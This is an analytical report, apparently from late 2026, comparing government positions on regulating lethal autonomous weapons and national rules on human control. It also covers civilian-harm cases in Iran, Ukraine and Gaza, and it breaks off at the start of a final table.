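France and Germany support the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the design and use of the rest. On 31 August they joined a statement supporting this approach that Brazil delivered for 39 parties to the CCW. Hungary, Kazakhstan and Pakistan also joined, but Britain and the United States did not.

France wants the definition to be broad and technology-neutral because the restrictions come later. In practice, human control consists of those restrictions on the weapon. Under the draft of December 2025, nobody may use a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For other LAWS, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that the system can be deactivated in time or can disable itself, and that it cannot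 significantly change its own mission without human intervention. A state could meet most of these requirements before launch, and nobody would have to approve each strike.

Turkey wanted more cautious wording. In August it welcomed the recognition that people may exercise control indirectly, and asked the Chair to restore a sentence explaining that control need not be constant or direct, because some systems must finish a mission or defend themselves while an enemy jams their communications. On the last day of the session, Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and that they create no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It also stated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

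Turkey's first point excludes little, because hardly any government had asked for an operator to steer a weapon at every moment. Its second has a greater effect, because a phrase that adds nothing to existing law cannot ban anything that is already lawful. Among the governments that spoke in August, Cuba, a one-party state, made one of the strongest demands. It argued that choosing a target during planning does not guarantee human control when the weapon strikes, and that the text should require meaningful control throughout design, activation, target selection and attack.

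### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the broad definition and begin negotiating a binding treaty in 2027. The ICRC considered the draft strong enough to start from but feared that it would do little more than restate IHL. It therefore proposed two further rules, which would ban LAWS that target people and restrict all other LAWS to "military objectives by nature".

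The second rule depends on a distinction in the law of war. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, however it is being used. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to carrying civilians. A person watching the bus might notice the change, but a weapon that searches for its shape would not. Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are always military removes much of the risk of such mistakes without requiring software that can understand the situation. It also means that an army could not use these weapons against requisitioned lorries or cars, even when attacking them would be lawful.

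Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, and the ICRC wanted it back.

### The munition under each position

No government has ruled on this munition. The answers below are inferred from each government's wording. The answers for Britain and Turkey also assume that both countries accept the Chair's reading of the September definition, since neither objected to it.

| Position | Is the munition a LAWS? | Is it prohibited? | Deciding word or phrase |
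|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | No | No | "Termination": an operator can recall it |
| China, 2022 | Probably | No, it is "acceptable" | "All" five characteristics |
| China, August 2026 | Doubtful, since it hunts vehicles | No | "Designed" to kill people |
| Russia | Only if the strike kills someone | No | "Death" |
| United States | Yes | No | "Criteria", which people may set in advance |
| France and Germany | Yes | Only if commanders cannot anticipate and limit its effects | "Specific", then "limited" |
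| Britain | Yes | Not if its use complies with IHL | "Specific" |
| Turkey | Yes | Not if its use complies with IHL | "Specific"; for control, "constant" |
| ICRC | Yes | Only if its profile includes vehicles that are not military by nature | "Nature" |

None of the positions prohibits the munition outright, so the disagreement is about conditions of use. The positions differ more if the munition searches for three days over a district instead of 30 minutes over a field. The risk to civilians then rises sharply, because traffic that was absent at launch may fill the roads by the second day. Under the two-tier approach, a lawful use could become a prohibited one because the commander can no longer anticipate the effects. The munition's status under China's five features would not change, because none of them concerns time or area.

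If an engineer removes the recall function, the munition gains one more of the five features. It still falls outside China's proposed ban because it distinguishes vehicles from other objects and does not learn. But it no longer fits China's description of an acceptable weapon, which people must be able to suspend at any time. Such weapons therefore fall into neither of the 2022 paper's two categories.

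### Is China's definition strategic ambiguity?

Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, argued in April 2018 that China might be keeping its legal position vague so that it could develop autonomous weapons while appearing to side with those who wanted a ban. On 13 April China's delegation had told the GGE that it wished to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous weapons, but stressed that it meant only their use, so states could still develop and build them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China that day to the list of countries calling for a ban. Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. China's position paper, issued a few days earlier, had left out the support for a binding protocol that China expressed in 2016.

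Kania also compared the five features with a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The 30-minute munition would easily fit that definition, though it was not a LAWS under the 2018 paper. This difference proves less than it seems to, because a dictionary has to cover a whole class of weapons and diplomats may reasonably seek to ban only part of it.

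A more recent critic, Gerald Mako, focuses on the requirement that a weapon have all five features at once. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), he argues that this requirement excludes many systems China is developing, including some that might fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, so China risks little by supporting a ban. This is the stronger criticism, because a weapon that attacks regardless of target and that nobody can stop would endanger the army that launched it, and few commanders would want one even without a ban.

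The criticism is that China's definition is narrow, but a narrow definition can still be clear. China published its list of features in 2018 and repeated it almost word for word in 2022, and anyone can use the list to work out that the ban does not cover the munition. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post about the 2023 article by the researchers Qiao-Franco and Bode, calls the definition "somewhat narrow", which understates how narrow it is. The post adds that China still endorsed a binding instrument when it proposed the features, which is evidence against the idea that China had quietly given up on a treaty.

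Other parts of China's position are ambiguous. There is no agreed test for whether a weapon is "always under human control", and Mako thinks that in practice the phrase allows a human to supervise a weapon without approving each strike. "When the conditions are mature" sets no date and lets China decide whether the conditions exist. A smaller uncertainty is that the 2022 paper describes its list of features as "not limited to" the five, but doesn't explain whether further features would widen or narrow the ban.

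These phrases give China freedom of action, but that does not show that China chose them for that purpose. Kania herself offers a reason to take the language of control seriously. The Chinese military prizes centralised command and hesitates to trust even its own people with much independence, so it has reason to want weapons it can stop. Other states have also sought definitions that suit their forces. Israel and India, like China, preferred wording based on what a weapon is designed to do, although they would have applied it to selecting and attacking targets rather than killing people.

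In September 2026, the GGE kept the sentence that China wanted to delete and did not adopt a test based on design. The Chair then read out an interpretation that covers weapons like the munition. No delegation objected, and China allowed the text to pass. China conceded little, because the text is not binding and leaves the definition open to revision. Its conduct therefore fits neither a plan to obstruct nor a change in its views.

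## What armed forces require of their own commanders

At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the United States rejected the phrase "human control". In June, President Trump ordered American security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "controllable". These positions are consistent because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a person can do without approving any particular attack. Governments' rules for their own forces often specify what a machine may do more exactly than their diplomacy does, though outsiders can read only some of those rules.

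### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It governs how the department designs, buys, tests and uses weapons with autonomous functions. It does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. Software that only proposes targets to an officer therefore appears to fall outside the directive, even if the officer relies heavily on its proposals.

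Officials first have to decide whether a weapon is autonomous. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The Chair of the GGE made the same distinction in September 2026. The 30-minute munition from the previous section is therefore an autonomous weapon under American rules too.

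A weapon's classification can depend on its crew's tactics. A homing munition that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it very likely that its seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, mainly those that defend people or equipment while an operator supervises. The table applies the rules to six invented examples.

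| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on one ship chosen by an operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A munition that searches an area for any vehicle matching a profile | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an officer supervises | Supervised defence against equipment | No |
| A supervised gun that guards a base and fires at people | Autonomous, with human targets | Yes, twice |
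| A microwave device that picks out vehicles and stops their engines | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Not a weapon system | The directive does not apply |

Three officials must approve a non-exempt weapon before its formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before the forces receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Both times, they check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The second time, they also check that training and doctrine are ready. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms,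 mission, operating environment or targets requires a new review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the department to announce them. Even with a waiver, the department must test the weapon, review its legality and design it for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without such approval. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it before it causes unacceptable damage, but senior officials may approve a weapon that works without supervision. If that weapon uses AI, the department's ethical principles still call for the ability to deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. The glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human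 judgment", so the approving officials decide what the phrase means for each weapon.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area its commander intended, or else to break off or request further input from an operator. States discussed similar limits for the Geneva text. The United States therefore seems to object less to such limits than to an international standard of "control" by which others could judge its forces.

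Under the directive, commanders in the field must use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, and with its operators' training. A commander with a supervised gun for shooting down missiles may not use it against people without specific approval. Anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Armed forces usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so a reader of the directive cannot tell what an officer may do in a particular operation.

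It is also unclear how often the review takes place. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 version of the rule. In January 2023 a defence official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual systems. Reviews may have taken place in secret, or every weapon up to then may have been exempt, in which case the strictest part of the rule had never restrained anything.

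### The revision ordered in June 2026

Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year. The update must ensure that the forces adopt AI systems deliberately and in a way that respects the chain of command. The memorandum leaves open whether the three-official review, the exemptions or the phrase about human judgment should change.

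The memorandum's general aim is to speed up deployment. Agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give security staff the most advanced models without delay, although it also calls for rigorous testing. It provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy would be secret from the start. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that updating the definitions would be enough.

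It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. Press reports from the autumn of 2026 on its plans for autonomous weapons do not mention a new text, but this is weak evidence, because those reports had other subjects and the department could have finished a revision without publishing it.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon had already approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not tell the public, but Bloomberg News obtained the document and described it in June, in a report that NDTV republished.

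A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine is more cautious elsewhere. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Whatever automated tools they use, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for compliance with the law of war.

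A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the new chapter concerns the future, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine. The reply also leaves the department to decide which decisions are critical. But it overstates what written policy requires, because Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that select and strike targets by themselves.

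A chapter about the future does not authorise any weapon, and a fully autonomous weapon would still need the approvals described above unless it were exempt or had a waiver. The doctrine probably matters more for decision-support software. The directive does not seem to cover such software, so the doctrine is one of the few documents with guidance for officers on how far to trust it. The latest publicly available edition dates from 2018.

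### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would build and supply drones and robotic systems for all American forces. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead the command. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each military service will also set up a component of the command.

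The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. An internal memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the latest date for proposing a commander to the president, and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. If it does not act, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

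Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to those of the army or navy to develop and buy equipment. The 2023 directive requires the services to design their weapons to allow human judgment, train the operators and submit autonomous weapons for senior approval. The new command would presumably take on the same duties for whatever it develops. The approving officials would remain outside the command, which matters because the memo describes its mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers.

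Hegseth was already pressing officials to approve some equipment faster. His memo of 28 September on defences against drones told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and required a signed explanation for every refusal, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo did not change the rules on using these defences, but an official who must justify every refusal in writing has a reason to approve doubtful cases. The same pressure could weaken the senior review even if its wording stayed the same.

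### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplies AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used them in operations against Iran. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its ban on fully autonomous weapons. According to the Bloomberg report, Anthropic argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

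Better technology could eventually resolve the concern about reliability. The Pentagon shares this concern in principle, since its directive requires officials to verify that a weapon works reliably before the forces receive it. The dispute on this point is over whether the developer or the buyer should judge if a model is good enough.

Anthropic's terms would have required the armed forces to have a human make the final decision on every use of force. That rule is stricter than anything in the directive, and the government had chosen not to impose it on itself.

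The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them, not companies, answer for the use of force. A supplier that could withdraw a tool during a war might also endanger the soldiers who depend on it. Trump's memorandum makes this argument into policy, though it does not name Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the forces rely on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads may make exceptions of up to a year, for example for operational needs or testing.

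This argument is strong against a company that could switch off a system during a battle. It is weaker against a company that sets conditions before it sells, because the Pentagon can then look for another supplier. It also doesn't address reliability, which the developer may know more about than the buyer. And if a human really is always in the loop for critical decisions, Anthropic's condition would have restricted the Pentagon little in 2026. The department may have objected because it wanted to keep the option of changing that practice, or because it opposed any supplier setting limits on principle.

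OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly requires human control only where the law or Pentagon policy already does. That policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so the agreement may restrict very little. The Pentagon could also change what the agreement covers by revising its policy.

### Britain and NATO

British policy sounds stricter than American policy. The Ministry of Defence says that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The requirement dates from a 2022 policy. The ministry's working rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, apply across defence, not only to weapons.

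In May 2026 British officials were considering a change that Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, described as lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets. The 2022 wording is looser, since a person can be involved in an attack without choosing each target.

Al Carns, as armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary because its adversaries will not accept the same limits. He also said this was consistent with official policy, according to the Greek news site in.gr in *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). He could be right on both points. If the appropriate level of human involvement depends on context, a minister can argue that very little is enough in an extreme case. Carns added that some British missile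 systems can already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. The scope of Britain's promise not to develop "fully" autonomous weapons therefore depends on how much human involvement keeps a weapon from counting as fully autonomous.

Britain is spending heavily on decision-support systems, which the promise does not cover. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop targeting and decision-making software for the army's Asgard programme over four years. A larger project, the Digital Targeting Web, is meant to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all British forces, according to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*. People would still make the decisions, but much faster and with far more machine-sorted information.

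The government that took office in summer 2026 has continued in this direction. In August it gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training military AI, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, argue that it should add mandatory testing and be more open about how it applies its policies. They also warn that Britain's dependence on American technology brings risks. One risk may be that British forces end up using systems designed to American requirements for human judgement.

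NATO members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It closely resembles one of the Pentagon's ethical principles. NATO's principles do not set up a body that can reject a weapon, and each member applies them to its own forces. Semafor reports that other NATO countries, such as Britain, are debating whether to relax their limits.

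### China, Russia and the problem of unpublished rules

In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he cites no evidence. Like Carns, he treats the supposed lack of limits elsewhere as a reason to move faster at home. However, these competitors may have rules that outsiders have not read.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in 2024 and again in April 2026, but anyone relying on published documents that May would have thought the doctrine dated from 2018. Such a mistake is much more likely about China than about the United States, which has a free press and a freedom of information law.

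China's public phrase, "always under human control", leaves each country to choose its own measures. Chinese officers and military academics write a good deal about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up command, but their articles do not bind commanders. The Chinese military's preference for centralised command is stronger evidence that internal rules exist, because a centralised military is likely to have strict rules on who may launch an autonomous weapon. Such rules would protect the leadership's authority but might do little for civilians.

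Russia has a written policy on weapons that use AI, a concept it adopted in 2022. A concept normally sets out aims and principles. Comparing Russia's rules with Directive 3000.09 would require knowing which officials can refuse a weapon, what they check and who can overrule them.

Combat use does not show what the rules are either. Cole and Wilkinson cite a New York Times report that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of such deaths in Ukraine without human involvement. Russian rules may have allowed the launch, the crew may have broken them, or there may have been no rule for that kind of drone. Ukraine, which has Western support, also uses drones that recognise and attack predetermined types of military target. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to select their own targets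 when Russian jamming cuts off the operator. These weapons may have spread more because of jamming than because of any difference in doctrine.

### Are Western rules stricter?

Western rules are more visible than Chinese or Russian ones, but there is no good evidence that they are stricter in general. Showing that would require comparing what each country's officers may do with the same weapon, and the orders that determine this are mostly secret in every country.

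The strongest evidence that Western states are stricter is the American senior review. Named officials can refuse a weapon at two stages, and a field commander cannot lawfully bypass them. Few governments have publicly described anything so specific. But the review has broad exemptions and can be waived, its central standard is undefined, and the public does not know whether it has ever stopped a weapon. Britain's commitments are worded more strictly but are flexible enough for a minister to reconcile them with removing the human altogether.

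Publishing rules has some value even if the rules are permissive. Because the Pentagon published Directive 3000.09, Congress can ask whether a particular weapon went through review, other governments can compare the directive with American statements in Geneva, and officers can cite it when a superior asks them to ignore it. Chinese officers may have a stricter rule, but foreigners cannot hold China to it because they have never seen it.

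The American advantage in openness is also shrinking. The Pentagon has not published its 2026 targeting doctrine, the new AI policy is to have a classified annex, and it is unclear whether a revised directive exists. If one does and it stays secret, outsiders will have to infer the American rule from official statements and battlefield reports, as they already do with much of China's and Russia's rules.

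## Positions and practice on protecting civilians

All the governments in this dispute accept that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether those rules protect civilians well enough when a machine picks the target. Several also face accusations of breaking the rules with weapons that people aimed.

### Is existing law enough?

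The United States, Russia, India and Israel argue that existing international humanitarian law is enough. Britain and Turkey take a similar view but accept more of the language of human control.

Opponents of a new treaty argue that international humanitarian law (IHL) regulates the harm an attack causes and the care an attacker takes, whatever weapon is used. The same rules have therefore governed artillery, bombers and guided missiles. They say an officer already breaks the law by sending a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a place where both are present. They also argue that a treaty based on today's weapons might ban more accurate ones developed later.

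Others besides Russia argue that machines could make fewer errors than people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares military AI with self-driving cars, which in his view still have horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. He adds that automation makes more strikes possible. If machines halved the rate of mistaken strikes and armies then launched three times as many strikes, the number of mistakes would rise by half.

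Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan are among the states that want new binding rules. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that its draft was ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The 42 included Kazakhstan and 14 NATO members, but not Britain. Some of the 42 may think existing law is adequate and only want it spelled out.

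The best argument for new rules is that IHL requires people to weigh the circumstances of an attack, and some weapons can strike without anyone doing so. Suppose a commander launches a munition that will search for army trucks, and ten minutes later a bus stops beside one. The law requires him to call off the attack once it is clear that the harm to civilians would be excessive. But he isn't watching, and the munition recognises only the shape of a truck. It cannot judge how much destroying that truck matters to the battle, so nobody weighs the military advantage of hitting it against the harm to the bus passengers.

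Supporters of a treaty can also cite the ban on anti-personnel mines as precedent. Indiscriminate attacks were already illegal when states agreed to the ban, but those states still wanted a specific rule, which is easier to teach to soldiers and harder to argue around.

The two sides are closer on particular cases than their statements suggest. Most lawyers on either side would probably accept a weapon that searches for and attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea for an hour, and reject one that does the same to trucks in a city for three days. They differ over who should decide which uses between these two cases are acceptable. Under existing law, each government decides for its own forces. A treaty based on the Geneva drafts would reduce this freedom less than its supporters hope, because the drafts require states to limit the area and duration of a weapon's operation but give no figures.

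### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". In 2025, the draft rules contained no such ban. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, considers the ban critical but thought that year that states were unlikely to add it soon.

The case for the ban is that people are harder to classify than equipment. A tank is a military objective even when parked, but a soldier becomes protected as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A shepherd with a rifle may look like a militiaman, and telling them apart can depend on a gesture or on knowing the village. A target profile based on shape or body heat doesn't include that information.

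Some supporters also object on moral grounds to letting a sensor reading determine whether a person dies, even if the machine were perfectly accurate. NDTV reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called LAWS "morally repugnant".

Military powers have practical reasons to resist a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. International humanitarian law allows armies to attack enemy soldiers, and the ban would remove one means of doing so. Much of the fighting in Ukraine is against soldiers on foot, and drones that need no operator are valuable there because jamming can cut the link between drone and operator. Some states also want automatic guns to guard bases and borders. American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons that fire at people, but it requires senior approval for them.

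Opponents of the ban can also fairly ask why a machine may destroy an army truck and kill the driver inside, but may not kill him after he steps out. Supporters can reply that software recognises trucks more reliably than it recognises combatants. That is a good answer on accuracy, but it doesn't help the moral argument for the ban, because in both cases the driver dies without any person having chosen him as a target.

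China's proposed ban, limited to weapons with all five of its features, would leave most anti-personnel autonomous weapons legal.

### The United States: civilian-harm policy and the strike on Minab

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. The following year Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, approved the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which put specialists in the military commands and created a center to collect lessons from past strikes. The specialists mapped where civilians were, estimated how many would be present and suggested ways to attack that were less dangerous to them.

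From 2025 Hegseth dismantled most of this. He cut several of the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 nevertheless has new material on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon also still counts some of the civilians it kills. It acknowledged killing 153 in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that figure excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

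The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 5,500 by 11 March, according to the Los Angeles Times and DefenseScoop. To plan strikes, they relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the system helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, which would make this AI-assisted targeting rather than autonomous attack. The moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations discussion said that American forces were also using some new autonomous weapons in the war, but no account of the Minab strike mentions one.

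On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, but there is no final count. People choose the location a Tomahawk flies to, so the error came before the launch.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound, and the military database still listed it as a Guards facility. By 2017 builders had walled off the school and given it separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officers at Central Command later used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to produce the coordinates, according to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism.

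The site was entered into Maven with other possible targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced hours of work on the target lists to a few minutes, and that the White House's demand for an overwhelming attack left less time to finalise them. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and it's unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

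Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti cited former military officials and others who blamed the people who had built up the target list over decades. They said software that compares old and new satellite images might have revealed the school, but that reviewers normally requested this check only after noticing something odd. In September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

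These accounts are compatible. People mislabelled the building, and other people later trusted software to catch the error, though it may not have been built to do so. Haste cannot fully explain the mistake, because the label had gone uncorrected through years of peace. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, according to a person familiar with the work.

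There is no evidence that a machine decided to attack the school, but outsiders still do not know whether Maven's software proposed it as a target or only ranked a target that an officer had entered, or how long anyone spent looking at it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven uses to summarise documents. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether Claude had played any part, but thought a human had made the final decision.

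On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, in the mission's view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that it was striking a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out. The White House accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

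Hegseth told CBS in March that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That may be true of American intentions, but the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Amnesty International USA argues that the attackers in Minab clearly failed to do so, whether or not they used AI. The strike gives some support to governments that see no gap in the law, because existing rules already prohibited it. It also shows that a general duty to verify targets achieves little when few people are assigned to do it or have the time. A treaty on LAWS would not have applied, since people chose the target.

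### Russia: piloted drones in Ukraine

Russia says that its forces do not attack civilians and that existing law is sufficient. But in *"They are hunting us"* (2025), the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian drone units had deliberately attacked civilians in the city of Kherson and nearby towns along the Dnipro river, and that these attacks amounted to war crimes and to murder as a crime against humanity. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians since July 2024 and injured hundreds more. They hit ambulances and people who were walking, cycling or travelling by bus.

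People piloted these drones. Some were small commercial aircraft that dropped explosives, and others flew into their targets and exploded. Live video from the drones' cameras let the operators see whom they were attacking, which is important evidence of intent. Russian channels published many of the recordings.

The larger Shahed-type drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, by contrast, usually fly without a pilot to coordinates that people enter before launch, and do not choose their own targets. The killing of three civilians in July 2026, reportedly by a fully autonomous Russian drone, differs from both.

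A rule requiring human control would not have protected the civilians of Kherson, because the people who attacked them had full control of their weapons. Such a rule might matter more as autonomous drones spread, but it cannot replace the ban on attacking civilians. The commission could not complete its inquiry into Russian claims that Ukrainian drones had struck civilians in occupied areas, partly because Russia gave it no access and did not answer its questions.

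### Israel: Lavender and The Gospel

Israel's best-known systems are decision-support software. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. The fullest account of Lavender is the journalist Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

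Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender, an AI targeting system, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to everyone on the list, Lavender misidentified about 3,700 people. The officers also said commanders accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

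The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It added that analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal requirements.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the army described what the system was for and what the rules required, while the officers described how people had used it under pressure. Staff at Central Command similarly expected more of Maven than its maker says it offered. Confirming the officers' account would require records of individual strikes, which the army has not published.

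Because people approved the strikes, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's proposed ban would not cover it. Yet the moral objection behind that ban seems to apply, because if the officers are right, a pattern in data largely determined who would die, and the people approving the strikes had little influence on that choice.

### China: policy without a combat record

China's *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that states should make sure new weapons comply with IHL and try to reduce collateral casualties. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so there is no recent wartime conduct to compare with its statements.

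This paper and the 2022 one on LAWS show that China accepts the same basic rules as other governments and wants to be able to stop its own weapons. They do not show how many civilian deaths a Chinese commander would accept for a given target, or whether anyone outside his chain of command would check the target. Inferring either from policy calls for caution, because anyone who predicted the 2026 American strikes from the 2022 American plan would have expected specialists to review the school. Foreign armies' use of Chinese-made drones is no better guide, since it reflects the buyers' rules.

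### Do declared positions predict conduct?

The table sorts the reported conduct by the part that people and machines played.

| State | Autonomous attack | AI-assisted targeting | Attack piloted or aimed by people, with no known AI role |
|---|---|---|---|
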